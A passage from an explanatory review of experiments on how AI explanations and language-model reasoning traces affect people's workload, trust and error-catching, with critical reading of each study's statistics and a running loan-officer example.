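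Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation in six scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone, and analysed responses from 104 people. Median trust was half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people given no explanation. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly. Winikoff expected shorter explanations to reduce cognitive load but did not measure it. He also excluded 27 people because their answers about trust were inconsistent, which is risky because trust was the outcome being measured.

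When all participants compared the two versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff gives a plausible reason why they preferred the full version in one scenario. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered why it hadn't tossed the pancake instead. That explanation omitted that the pancake was ready, because it has to be ready for either method, but people wondering why the robot had flipped it at that moment needed that fact. Winikoff recommends letting users say which alternative they have in mind.

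## Experiments with language models' reasoning text

Many language models now write out their working before they answer. This reasoning trace differs from the written reasons in the experiments above because it mainly serves to help the model reach an answer, and nobody edits it for readers. Traces can also be very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per mathematics question, which is perhaps 10,000 words, or 40 minutes of reading.

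Interfaces differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show. Suppose the bank replaced its points tool with a language model. If the interface showed no reasoning, the loan officer would see only "Decline". In a summary, she might read that the model compared debts with income, considered the two late payments and gave some credit for steady employment. The full trace might run to several pages, in which the model calculates the debt ratio three times, drafts an approval, abandons it and goes back to the late payments.

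*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models' written reasoning did not match the computation behind their answers. Readers who put effort into a reasoning trace may therefore not learn how the model reached its answer, even if the trace helps them with the problem.

### Solving problems with and without the reasoning

Fernandes and colleagues also compared all three options in an experiment. Their 559 American participants each worked through ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each problem appeared next to an AI chat window, which participants had to consult at least once before moving on. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer, and the third saw the full trace, followed by a button that revealed the answer. The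 AI was right on five of the ten problems, so anyone who copied its answers would score about 5.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Raw TLX (0–100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Mental demand | 71.4 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| Physical demand | 27.0 | 33.6 | 39.4 |
| Effort | 67.4 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
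| Frustration | 38.2 | 29.7 | 28.8 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Average study time | 43 min | 51 min | 59 min |

People with the full trace solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups, while the summary made no significant difference. Total workload did not differ significantly (p = .438), and Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the traces imposed no additional load. The study had more than 180 people in each group, which makes it a better test than most in this field, but judging by the published standard deviations, either kind of trace could still have raised total workload by about 4 points.

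Compared with the answer alone, the summary also raised physical demand by 12 points and lowered frustration by 9, changes that partly cancel out in the total. Fernandes and colleagues tested only the total, but given their standard deviations, both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Physical demand accounts for all of the small rise in the total, though it is hard to see why a short summary would be physically taxing. Without that scale, the averages are 47.2 for the answer alone, 47.5 for the full trace and 46.8 for the summary. The fall in frustration is easier to explain. A bare answer that contradicts your own may be annoying because it gives you no reasoning to dispute.

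Study time is a poor measure of reading effort here because both trace groups also had to answer three extra questions after every problem, such as how useful they had found the reasoning. Those thirty extra ratings could easily take several minutes. The summary group also took longest despite having less to read than the full-trace group, so the amount of text can't explain the pattern.

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group solved the fewest, so it overestimated itself the most, by 2.4 problems compared with 1.7 for the answer-only group. Yet it rated its performance on the TLX almost the same as the answer-only group did (33.4 and 32.8, where 0 is best). These results show that the questionnaire can fail to detect misplaced confidence.

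Both kinds of trace raised trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and people also found the chatbot more interesting to use. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this appeal, more than trust, led people to overestimate their scores. But people rated the chatbot after estimating their scores, so believing they had done well may have made them like it more.

### Why the full-trace group did worse

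It is unclear whether the trace caused the lower score. OpenAI's GPT-5, which supplied the answers and summaries in two of the groups, doesn't reveal its full traces, so the researchers used another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for the third. They matched the two models' scores on the ten problems, but people could ask unlimited follow-up questions, and the models may have differed in how well they answered these or how convincing they sounded when wrong.

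Another difference is that participants had to press a button to see the model's answer. Fernandes and colleagues wanted people to think before seeing it, so they regard the drop in scores as a conservative estimate of the harm. That is plausible, but anyone who didn't press the button had to work out the answer from a long and possibly rambling text.

Comparing the summary with the answer alone avoids both problems, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing anything. Their scores differed by 0.07 problems, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 lower to 0.2 higher with the summary, so any benefit on problems like these was probably tiny. The rise in trust is less certain, because only the summary group repeatedly had to answer questions about the AI's reasoning, which might have affected how they felt about it.

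More trust without better answers is a problem when the AI is wrong half the time. Whether it led to overreliance is unclear, because the main analysis uses total scores and doesn't separate problems the AI got right from those it got wrong. People's own descriptions suggest it may have. Just over a third of the full-trace group said they mostly took the AI's answers, and only a fifth said they compared its reasoning with their own. About a tenth complained about the trace itself. One person called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to "dumb it down", in effect requesting the summary that a different group got by default.

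### Rating a text and rating a task

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) seems to show the opposite about workload. People rated the cognitive load of long traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, at an average of 4.59 out of 5. The researchers were mainly interested in training, and taught smaller models to answer questions using R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short chains of reasoning generated by a rule-based program. The long traces produced the best models, but people rated them the least interpretable.

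*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, an earlier paper by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), describes the ratings in more detail. Four groups of 25 people each read five worked examples containing a question, an answer and one type of reasoning. Mental demand averaged 4.65 for the raw traces, 2.87 for summaries of under 100 words, and 2.31 for the rule-based reasoning. Frustration was 4.58 for the raw traces and between 2.0 and 2.5 for the other types.

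The paper labels these numbers medians, but 25 people using a five-point scale can't produce a median of 4.65, so they are presumably means. The test statistic for mental demand (U = 194) implies a lot of overlap between the groups. If you paired every reader of raw traces with every reader of rule-based reasoning, the rule-based reader would report at least as much demand in about three pairs out of ten, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 4.65 and 2.31.

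Even if the ratings are right, they don't contradict Fernandes and colleagues. A load of 4.59 would be about 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, twice the TLX scores in the law-school experiment, but the participants were rating different tasks. Bhambri's participants were given the answer and only had to read the reasoning and judge it, so "How mentally demanding was the task?" was in practice a question about the text. Fernandes's participants rated an hour of solving logic problems, which were demanding (71 out of 100) even without any reasoning to read. A tedious trace adds little to that. They could also skim the trace, ignore it, or use it in place of some of their own thinking, and any of these would offset the work of reading.

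So raw traces can be unpleasant to read closely without raising the workload of people who are free to skim or skip them. The interpretability ratings also show only that people felt they understood, because they are based on agreement with statements like "I understood the reasoning followed by the model". Bhambri and colleagues did not measure trust or test whether readers could find a mistake.

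### Reorganising the trace

Several researchers have tried to make reasoning text easier to use. Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, which uses a second language model to sort the text into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, rechecking it and giving the final answer. Readers see a summary of each phase and can click down to the original text. One version shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and another shows them as a timeline. Eighteen people tried both versions and the plain text, with a different problem each time.

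In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 American undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. One was ordinary text. The other three let students step through the same reasoning as highlighted text, simplified program code, or a graph with arrows between the quantities. These three also kept the problem and its key numbers next to the reasoning, which should reduce split attention.

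In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) changed the text as well as the layout. A language model wrote its solution in steps, each restating the facts it relied on, and readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it used. Eighty people checked four solutions, either in this form or as ordinary reasoning. They could also send the model a correction, and it would then rewrite the rest of its solution.

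The most direct comparison of formats is *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* by Lim, Shin and Hong (2026). Fifty people saw GPT-5's reasoning in six forms:

- a direct answer with little working;
- plain step-by-step reasoning;
- the majority answer from several attempts, with one attempt shown;
- a plan followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller subproblems;
- a general template applied to the problem.

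Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, asked whether people react to the quality of the reasoning. In their fact-checking experiment, 68 people each saw six claims with an AI's answer and reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted flaw, and it ended with a confident sentence, a hesitant one or neither. It appeared immediately, after a delay, or only when people clicked a button.

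| Study | Compared with | Load | Catching errors | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felder and colleagues | The trace as plain text | Median TLX 20.5 → 12.5 with blocks; 15.0 with the timeline (not significant) | 16 or 17 of 18 people judged the answer correctly in every format | No trust questionnaire; similar confidence in own judgement |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same reasoning as plain text | Not rated; 65 s → 58–60 s per solution (not significant) | Found the wrong step: 66% → 79–85% | Not measured |
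| Schröppel | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Not measured; ease of use 5.7 → 6.1 of 7 | Judged solutions correctly: 68% → 62% (not significant) | 6.0 → 6.1 of 7 (not significant) |
| Lim and colleagues | The other five formats | Not measured; ease of understanding from 3.1 to 4.1 of 5 | Found the wrong step: from 52% to 96% | Willingness to rely from 3.3 to 4.0 of 5 |
| Sun and colleagues | Sound reasoning, other certainty wording, other timing | Not measured | Not tested directly | 4.1 → 3.8 of 5 when the reasoning was flawed |

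### Whether the new layouts saved effort

Only Felder and colleagues used a workload questionnaire, the TLX, and their results only partly support their claim that both visualisations reduced perceived effort. The blocks significantly lowered the TLX score and the timeline significantly lowered a separate one-question rating of difficulty, but neither significantly lowered both. Of the six TLX scales, only performance differed significantly, and only for the blocks, so the clearest change was that people felt more successful. They didn't finish significantly faster with either visualisation.

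Participants still complained about the plain trace, which one compared to "a book without chapters". Rechecking made up 65% of the steps in the trace for a simple sum and 88% for a question about dates. Collapsing the rechecking into one labelled block should reduce searching, at least for readers who only want to know what the model did.

Zhou and colleagues used response time as a proxy for effort. Their abstract reports faster responses with the interactive formats, but no two formats differed significantly in response time. They report a significant overall difference in time (H = 13.12, p = .004). However, they give the same figures for two measures of accuracy, so at least some of them are almost certainly copying errors.

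Schröppel wanted to reduce extraneous load but did not measure it. The self-contained steps save readers from searching for earlier facts, but they also repeat those facts, and the model's output was about three times as long as ordinary reasoning (partly because of hidden formatting tags). Cognitive load theory can't predict whether the reduction in split attention will outweigh the added redundancy. People found the new format easier to use and more useful, but the tests were one-sided, and the difference in usefulness would probably not have been significant in the two-sided tests that Schröppel used for accuracy.

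### Finding the mistake

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that a clearer layout helps people catch errors. All three interactive formats beat plain text, and students using the graph format found the wrong step 85% of the time, compared with 66% for plain text. The solutions had between four and seven steps, so people could not do this well by guessing.

Their other measure is much less convincing. Students with the graph correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong 86% of the time, against 74% with text. But nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who marked them all as wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. The higher scores could therefore partly reflect students being more suspicious of every solution. With just one correct solution per student, the experiment could hardly detect whether they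 were marking correct solutions as wrong. It therefore seems premature for Zhou and colleagues to take the results as a sign of more appropriate reliance.

Schröppel's experiment is fairer in this respect, because two of the four solutions were right and two were wrong. The structured format did not help. People judged 62% of solutions correctly with it and 68% without it, when guessing would give 50%. Only 13 of the 37 people with the structured format recognised at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. This difference could still be due to chance, but it favours ordinary reasoning, even though people found the structured format more useful.

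Both experiments used the same collection of school mathematics problems, so the subject matter doesn't explain why their results disagree. The amount of text might, because Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning, while Schröppel gave readers far more of it. The mistakes also differed, since Zhou's came from a dataset of deliberately inserted errors and Schröppel's were the model's own. If a model misreads a problem at the start, every later step can still look consistent, and highlighting how the steps depend on one another won't expose the mistake.

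ReTrace doesn't show whether visualisations help people notice a wrong answer, because its problems were too easy. In one, a woman sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and the reader has to judge whether the AI's total is right. Nearly everyone could do that in any format. The visualisations did help people describe the model's strategy, with median scores of 1.5 out of 2 against 1.0 for plain text. They also helped people estimate how much of the trace was rechecking, but the screen displayed that figure. With the blocks, 13 people found the step at which the model became confident, compared with 11 with plain text and 8 with the timeline.

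### The formats people prefer

In the comparison of six formats, plain step-by-step reasoning did best. People found the wrong step 96% of the time and raised false alarms on 8% of correct solutions. With the plan-first format, they found the wrong step 57% of the time and raised false alarms on 19%. Yet more people chose the plan-first format as their overall favourite, and they were almost as willing to rely on it (3.9 out of 5, against 4.0 for plain steps).

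Lim and colleagues see a mismatch between what people like and what helps them, but the preference and the false alarms are both weak evidence for it. The plan-first format won by only 13 votes to 11, though 24 of the 50 people preferred some form of planning or decomposition if the subproblem format is counted too. The false-alarm rates rest on few judgments, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, either with or without an error. The lowest and highest rates, 8% and 21%, are consistent with 2 false alarms out of 26 and 5 out of 24.

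The difference in how well people found errors in plain steps and in plans is too large to dismiss in the same way. But people saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct solution in one format could reveal the mistake in the next. The random order spread this advantage across the formats, but the high success rates are still a poor guide to how well people would check an unfamiliar answer.

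Ease of understanding did not reliably predict success either. Plain steps were the easiest to understand and the best for finding errors, but people also found 90% of the errors in the subproblem format, which had the second-lowest rating for ease. Some of those errors were in factual questions that most other formats didn't cover, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a format that feels laborious can help people find errors, perhaps because it makes them look at each part separately.

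### A confident sentence costs nothing to read

Sun and colleagues found that people accepted the AI's answer slightly less often when its reasoning was flawed (86% of the time) than when it was sound (94%). The answers seem to have been correct in both cases, so the difference doesn't measure how well people catch wrong answers. In the published example, the AI states that Miami is in California, then correctly answers that it is not on the West Coast. Someone who knows where Miami is should accept that answer and ignore the reasoning.

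The closing sentence had at least as much influence. People accepted 96% of answers when the AI sounded certain, 91% when it expressed neither certainty nor hesitation, and 84% when it sounded hesitant. Trust followed the same order. Such a sentence takes a second or two to read and, in this experiment, was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. In open comments, participants said they checked the AI's logic, and many probably did, but they also relied on how confident the AI sounded.

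Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference. With only 22 or 23 people per version, the study could have missed a fair-sized effect. Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning, but they had no group without reasoning. The closest was the on-request version, in which people could always click a button to see the reasoning.

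### Do easier traces help or just feel better?

So far, the evidence that reader-friendly reasoning text makes people feel better is broader than the evidence that it helps them catch errors. Summaries left people less frustrated and more trusting but no better at logic problems. Self-contained steps seemed easier to use, but people were no better at spotting mistakes. The exception is Zhou's experiment, where students located errors more often after the researchers rearranged the reasoning without lengthening it. The benefit was sizeable, and it fits the prediction that readers have more capacity for checking when they spend less effort searching for and matching information.

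The benefit was also seen in people whose only task was to look for mistakes and who found one in nearly every solution. A loan officer using a good AI tool would rarely meet mistakes and would not have been told to look for them. To find out whether a clearer trace helps her, researchers would need to keep the reasoning the same, make most of the answers right, and record workload, missed errors and false alarms together. None of these experiments did all of that. Until one does, a bank has better grounds for rearranging a trace than for adding to it, and officers' praise for the new layout is not evidence that they are catching more errors.

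## Measures taken while people work

Nearly all the workload results so far come from questionnaires that people filled in from memory after a task. Researchers can also infer workload while people work, from how quickly they respond to a side task, their brain activity or their eyes. Few researchers have done this with AI explanations, and their results don't always match what people report.

### Answering a buzzer

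In a detection-response task, people press a button whenever they notice a simple signal, such as a light, a beep or a vibration, while doing their main task. The method comes from research on distracted driving. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) describes the usual procedure, in which a signal comes every three to five seconds and drivers respond by pressing a button strapped to a finger. A response counts if it arrives between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal.

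Researchers reason that a demanding main task leaves less capacity for anything else, so people respond to signals more slowly and miss more of them. Suppose the loan officer wears a small vibrating motor on her shoulder and responds each time it buzzes. If she takes 400 milliseconds on average when the screen shows only "Decline" and 440 when it shows the weighted factors, researchers would infer that reading the factors is more demanding. They would need many files to be sure, because 30 seconds of reading yields only seven or eight responses.

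The signal should use a different sense from the main task. A flashing light would interfere with reading, so a vibration is better for a task like the officer's. But she still has to press a button, which is awkward if she is also typing. The side task also takes some effort. Stojmenova and Sodnik found that drivers drove at a less steady speed when they had to answer signals, although their pupils showed no sign of extra load.

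Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, points out that slow responses can mean a person is drowsy or disengaged rather than under high workload. Several teams found slower responses in semi-automated driving, where the car steers and the driver only has to watch. Some concluded that supervising the car was hard work, while others, including Biondi's own team, concluded that drivers had too little to do. Biondi advises adding other measures, and this advice also applies to studies of people who supervise an AI tool, because they are in much the same position as these drivers.

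### Brain waves and eyes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets more demanding, theta waves (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second) grow stronger over the front of the head, and alpha waves (roughly 8 to 12) grow weaker towards the back. Researchers can combine the two:

Workload index = theta at the front / alpha at the back

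Alpha waves also grow stronger when people relax. If the officer's theta stays at 6, in arbitrary units, while her alpha rises from 3 to 4, her theta-to-alpha ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. That could mean that the explanation made her job easier or that she had stopped paying close attention. Researchers also have to filter out the electrical signals produced by blinks and muscle movements.

Pupils widen with mental effort. Mathôt (2018), in *Pupillometry*, describes a classic experiment in which people did arithmetic in their heads. Their pupils widened more for harder problems, so 16 × 23 would have more effect than 7 × 8. But pupils also respond to light, so an explanation on a dark background could widen them without requiring extra thought. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (2026) lists emotion, lack of sleep and caffeine as other influences.

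Eye trackers also record where people look and how long they pause on each spot. In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) had 150 people operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. People doing two monitoring tasks at once paused for less time on each spot than people doing one, probably because they had two windows to watch. Screen layout is therefore the main thing that can be mistaken for workload when people read AI explanations. An extra panel will keep a reader's eyes moving even if everything in it is easy to understand.

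### Reading code with a chatbot

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) used a vibrating signal to measure the workload of 20 computer science students while they read short Java programs. Each student read six programs of about 30 to 70 lines, three with Google's Gemini chatbot on a second screen and three without AI. After a few minutes of reading, they took a quiz of four multiple-choice questions, with the code still visible but without the chatbot. They then filled in the NASA-TLX and rated how easy the task had been.

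Students responded 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with the chatbot. For someone who normally takes half a second, that is a delay of 56 milliseconds. The difference was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when nobody had the chatbot. They also missed 7% of signals in the chatbot tasks, compared with 3% in the others.

Neither questionnaire's ratings differed significantly between conditions (p = .18 for the TLX and .16 for ease). The title implies that the chatbot made the work feel easier, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that, and the paper doesn't report the average ratings or which condition's were higher. Quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with the chatbot and 3.23 without. Students got full marks on at least half the tasks in both conditions, so the quiz was too easy to reveal much benefit or loss.

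Typing alone could have caused the slowdown, because students typed only when they had the chatbot and couldn't easily type a question and press a button at the same time. An experimenter noted when students were typing, and the researchers checked these notes against screen recordings and discarded every response from those periods, 2.6% of the total. The slowdown would have been 13.5% if they had kept those responses. This correction may be too strict, since working out what to ask is part of the mental work of using a chatbot. It also can't remove every physical effect, such as a delay while a hand returns from the keyboard, but the quiz result doesn't have this problem.

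Boredom is also an unlikely cause. In this experiment, students responded more slowly during the quiz than during the less demanding reading phase, with or without the chatbot.

The experiment provides much less evidence about AI explanations than about chatbots. Students could ask Gemini whatever they liked, or paste in the code and request a summary. They had to think of questions, wait for replies, read them, compare them with the code and switch between screens, and any of these could have slowed their responses. In the comparison condition, students had no AI. Gemini's explanations were usually about the code, not the reasons for its own answers.

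Students' comments suggest that they used the chatbot in different ways. Most treated it as a guide and checked it against the code, particularly when the code was complex. Some used it only to confirm what they had already worked out. About a quarter mainly read the chatbot's text instead of the code, and one person complained of missing vital information in its "excessive and incomprehensive writing". White and colleagues did not measure trust on a scale, but many students said they trusted the chatbot more readily when the code was simple.

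White and colleagues interpret the slower responses in the quiz as a sign that students who had used the chatbot understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. This fits the idea that building understanding takes effort which people can postpone but not avoid. A less worrying explanation is that students who had skimmed the code could still read it during the quiz, so they may only have moved some of the work from one phase to the other. Total work depends on time as well as intensity, and the paper does not compare how long students spent on each phase.

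The researchers also write that the extra workload was the same regardless of experience with Java. But the smallest of their four experience groups had only one student, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference.

### Heatmaps for air traffic controllers

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. The researchers measured the EEG of 21 people at a French training school for controllers and pilots while they dealt with simulated conflicts between aircraft. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and ten were students near the end of their training. An AI proposed new routes to keep the aircraft apart. In one condition, participants saw only the proposed routes and the orders they would have to give. In the other, they also saw a heatmap with safe changes of course in green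 and dangerous ones in red, which showed why the AI had chosen one route over another.

The workload index was lower when the AI's answer came with a heatmap than when it was shown alone (F(1,19) = 5.22, p = .034). Experts and students did not differ in this respect. Because the comparison was with the answer alone, this experiment isolates the effect of an explanation, unlike the chatbot experiment.

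The size of the heatmap's effect on workload depends on how it is calculated. About 93% of the variation in the workload index came from differences between people, which are irrelevant to whether the heatmap helps. The heatmap accounted for 1.6% of all the variation, the figure given in the paper, but about 22% of the variation within individuals. For the EEG measure of acceptance, the paper gives the within-person figure, 16%, under the same label. The published figures therefore make the effect on acceptance look ten times as large as the effect on workload, although the effect on workload was somewhat larger when both are measured within individuals.

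The evidence is still thin. Each person completed one scenario per condition, after a warm-up. The researchers tested four outcomes, and a p-value of .034 would not be significant after correction for that many tests, although lower workload was one of their stated predictions.

The other outcomes were mixed:

- Participants were more willing to use the AI with the heatmap (p = .048), on a score that combined wanting to use it with liking the interface.
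- They did not think that the heatmap made any difference to how much the AI would help their work (p = .620).
- The EEG measure of acceptance, which compares alpha waves on the right and left of the forehead, did not change significantly (p = .070). Cartocci and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that the heatmap produced more positive implicit responses.

Students were more enthusiastic than experts about the AI in both conditions. In interviews, students generally preferred the heatmap, while experts came to favour the plain solution. The experts warned that heatmaps could clutter the display and hide critical information, yet their workload index fell about as much as the students'. Perhaps the experts were thinking of a busy real shift, where clutter matters more than in a single simulated conflict.

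A lower index alone does not show that the heatmap helped controllers do their job. Controllers have to check that a proposed route is safe, and seeing the safe and dangerous areas could spare them some of that work. But a reassuring green area might also have led them to check less, and either effect would plausibly lower the index. The researchers collected no data on speed, accuracy or missed conflicts, which could have distinguished the two. They also did not ask participants to rate their workload, so it is unknown whether participants would have noticed the difference.

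### Explanations drawn on the picture

An earlier pair of experiments tested whether the design of a visual explanation affects load, and whether load affects people's confidence in the AI. Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022), in *Designing for Confidence*, showed people photographs that an AI had given labels such as "elephant", with a visual explanation of which parts had led to the label. The explanation was a cloud of dots, a heatmap or an outline, and it appeared either on top of the photograph or on a black background. Everyone saw all six versions, so the experiments compared explanations only with one another.

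In Karran and colleagues' online experiment, 206 people rated how confident they were that the AI would label the next picture correctly. Confidence averaged 5.01 out of 7 when explanations were placed over the photograph and 4.55 when they were shown separately. Among the explanations placed over the photograph, style made no difference. Among the separate ones, confidence was highest with the dots, which preserved the most detail, perhaps because people could still recognise the object. Confidence was also higher when the AI had just been right (5.27) than when it had just been wrong (4.29). The experiment did not test understanding.

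In the laboratory, 19 people did a similar task while an eye tracker measured their pupils. Antoine Hudon and colleagues first reported the results in 2021. Pupils were smaller when the explanation was on the photograph, which the researchers took as a sign of lower load. The split-attention effect predicts this, since people don't have to match two pictures. The 2021 analysis also found that confidence was lower when load was higher.

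In their 2022 paper, Karran and colleagues tested whether the overlay raised confidence because it was easier to process. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, and found no significant effect through load. They concluded that load does not explain the link between design and confidence, which is too strong a conclusion from 19 people. The 95% confidence interval for the overlay ran from −0.89 to 0.41, wide enough to include an effect about as large as the whole difference in the online experiment.

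The pupil results also depend on the lighting. A black background should widen the pupils, which would make the separate explanations look more demanding than they were. The researchers measured the light from the screen and found no significant difference between versions. But all six versions averaged between 1.61 and 1.67 lux, barely above the 1.59 of an idle screen, so their homemade sensor may have been too crude to detect differences that affect pupil size.

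Load was low for one of the separate versions, the heatmap on a black background. The researchers suspected that people found this picture too abstract, gave up on it and made a snap judgement. If so, pupil size has the same weakness as effort ratings, which also fall when people stop trying.

The air traffic experiment has since given some support to drawing explanations on the display people already use, though it did not compare this with showing them separately. No experiment described here has repeated Karran's comparison using AI explanations that people need for a real decision.

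### Why the measures disagree

| Study | Compared with | During the task | Workload rating | Accuracy | Trust or acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | No AI | Responses 11.2% slower | No significant difference | 3.22 and 3.23 of 4 | Comments only |
| Cartocci and colleagues | The AI's solution alone | EEG index lower | Not collected | Not measured | More willing to use it |
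| Karran and colleagues (laboratory) | Other visual explanations | Pupils smaller with overlays | Not collected | Not measured | Confidence higher with overlays |

Only White and colleagues both asked for a rating and measured workload during the task, and the results did not match. Such mismatches are common in workload research. In a 2015 experiment, Matthews and colleagues recorded brain waves, heartbeat, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, and eye movements, and also asked for ratings. Individual measures were reliable, and several responded to changes in the task, but they were largely unrelated to one another, and the researchers found no general workload factor behind them. People with high TLX scores were not noticeably more likely to show high workload on the sensors.

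The measures can rank tasks differently. When the same research group tested 81 people in a simulated nuclear control room, workload ratings were highest for spotting changes in gauges. Heart rate and blood flow to the left side of the brain indicated the highest workload for checking that controls were set correctly, and some EEG results suggested that spotting changes was the least demanding task.

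*Objective Assessment of Cognitive Workload in Surgery* (2024), a systematic review of research on surgeons, took questionnaires as the standard and found that EEG detected changes in workload 100% of the time, eye measures 90% and heart measures 76%. However, measures can detect the same change in workload without ranking people in the same order. A much harder operation may raise most surgeons' ratings and widen most surgeons' pupils, even if the surgeons with the highest ratings don't have the widest pupils. Two versions of an AI explanation usually differ far less than an easy and a hard operation, so the measures are less likely to agree.

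Imprecise measurement may explain part of the disagreement. White and colleagues had 8,048 responses to the buzzer but only 120 TLX scores, one for each student and task. The chatbot could have raised perceived workload by several points without the difference reaching significance. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, accept that poor measurement contributes to such conflicts but doubt that it fully explains them. If imprecision is the main reason, null results from questionnaires mean only that the studies had too few participants.

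The measures may also track different things. A slow response to a vibration shows that a person had little attention to spare at that moment, whereas a rating is their judgement of the whole task. In one driving study that the 2019 paper cites, people reported less effort when the lanes were wider, although they also drove considerably faster, which presumably took more effort. They seem to have rated the demands of the road and not the effort of driving at the speed they chose. Similarly, a loan officer might rate a stack of files as easy because the files were easy, even though she had worked hard to read the explanations.

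If workload is not a single thing, the questionnaire and the buzzer measure different things, and neither can be used to correct the other. A questionnaire is still a good way to find out how work feels, which affects whether people keep using a tool. It does not justify claiming that an explanation adds no load, as Fernandes and colleagues did for reasoning traces because total TLX scores did not change, even though people with traces took longer. It is equally wrong to treat the buzzer as the true measure of workload and the rating as a mistaken impression of it, as White and colleagues tend to do.

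Poor memory is another possible explanation, and the 2019 paper notes that peaks and surprises can have a disproportionate influence on ratings. White's students gave their ratings after the quiz, a couple of minutes after they had stopped using the chatbot. They may have remembered the quiz best, and the difference in response times was also smallest there. If memory is the cause, ratings are most trustworthy straight after a short task, which is when Herm's students gave theirs (after each X-ray), and least trustworthy after a long session, particularly if the work of reading an explanation came in short bursts. Researchers could fix this by asking for ratings more often.

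White and colleagues favour the idea that people never noticed the effort. They argue that chatbots are meant to feel effortless, so people write prompts, judge replies and switch between screens without being aware of the work involved. Or people may notice the effort but not count it, because effort that seems productive doesn't feel like a burden. In either case, asking people more often would not help. Questionnaires would underestimate workload most for the explanations that people find pleasant or useful, which are also the ones that designers are most likely to recommend.

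David and colleagues' meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt this last account. It found that mental effort is generally unpleasant, so people ought to notice a good deal of it. White's data can't settle this, because the paper doesn't report whether the students who slowed down most also gave the highest ratings. A follow-up could check that, and could interrupt some students with a one-question rating while the chatbot was still open. If those ratings rose while the later TLX scores stayed flat, poor memory would be the better explanation. If both stayed flat, in a study large enough to detect a small rise, it would be more likely that people either don't notice the extra work or don't think of it as effort.

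## Experiments that change the effort of checking an answer

Buzzers and eye trackers can show how hard people are working, but people also choose how hard to work. A loan officer who sees "Decline" above a list of factors can check the factors, ignore them and assess the file herself, or just click to confirm. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose between these options by weighing effort against benefit. They think this is why explanations so often fail to stop people from following wrong advice.

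### Accept, check or do it alone

The idea comes from behavioural economics. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort but lets its mistakes through, while checking the answer or doing the task alone can catch those mistakes but takes more effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough that people choose it over the other two options.

In an example with invented numbers, the loan tool is wrong on one file in ten, and each wrong decision later takes up 40 minutes of the officer's time. If she accepts every answer, she loses an average of 4 minutes per file. If she checks the explanation or does the file herself, she still gets one file in 40 wrong, so she loses an average of 1 minute per file later, plus the time she spends now.

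| File and explanation | Accept | Check | Do it alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short file, explanation in codes | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Do it alone |
| Short file, explanation in plain words | 0 + 4 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Do it alone |
| Long file, explanation in codes | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 12 + 1 = 13 | Accept |
| Long file, explanation in plain words | 0 + 4 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 12 + 1 = 13 | Check |

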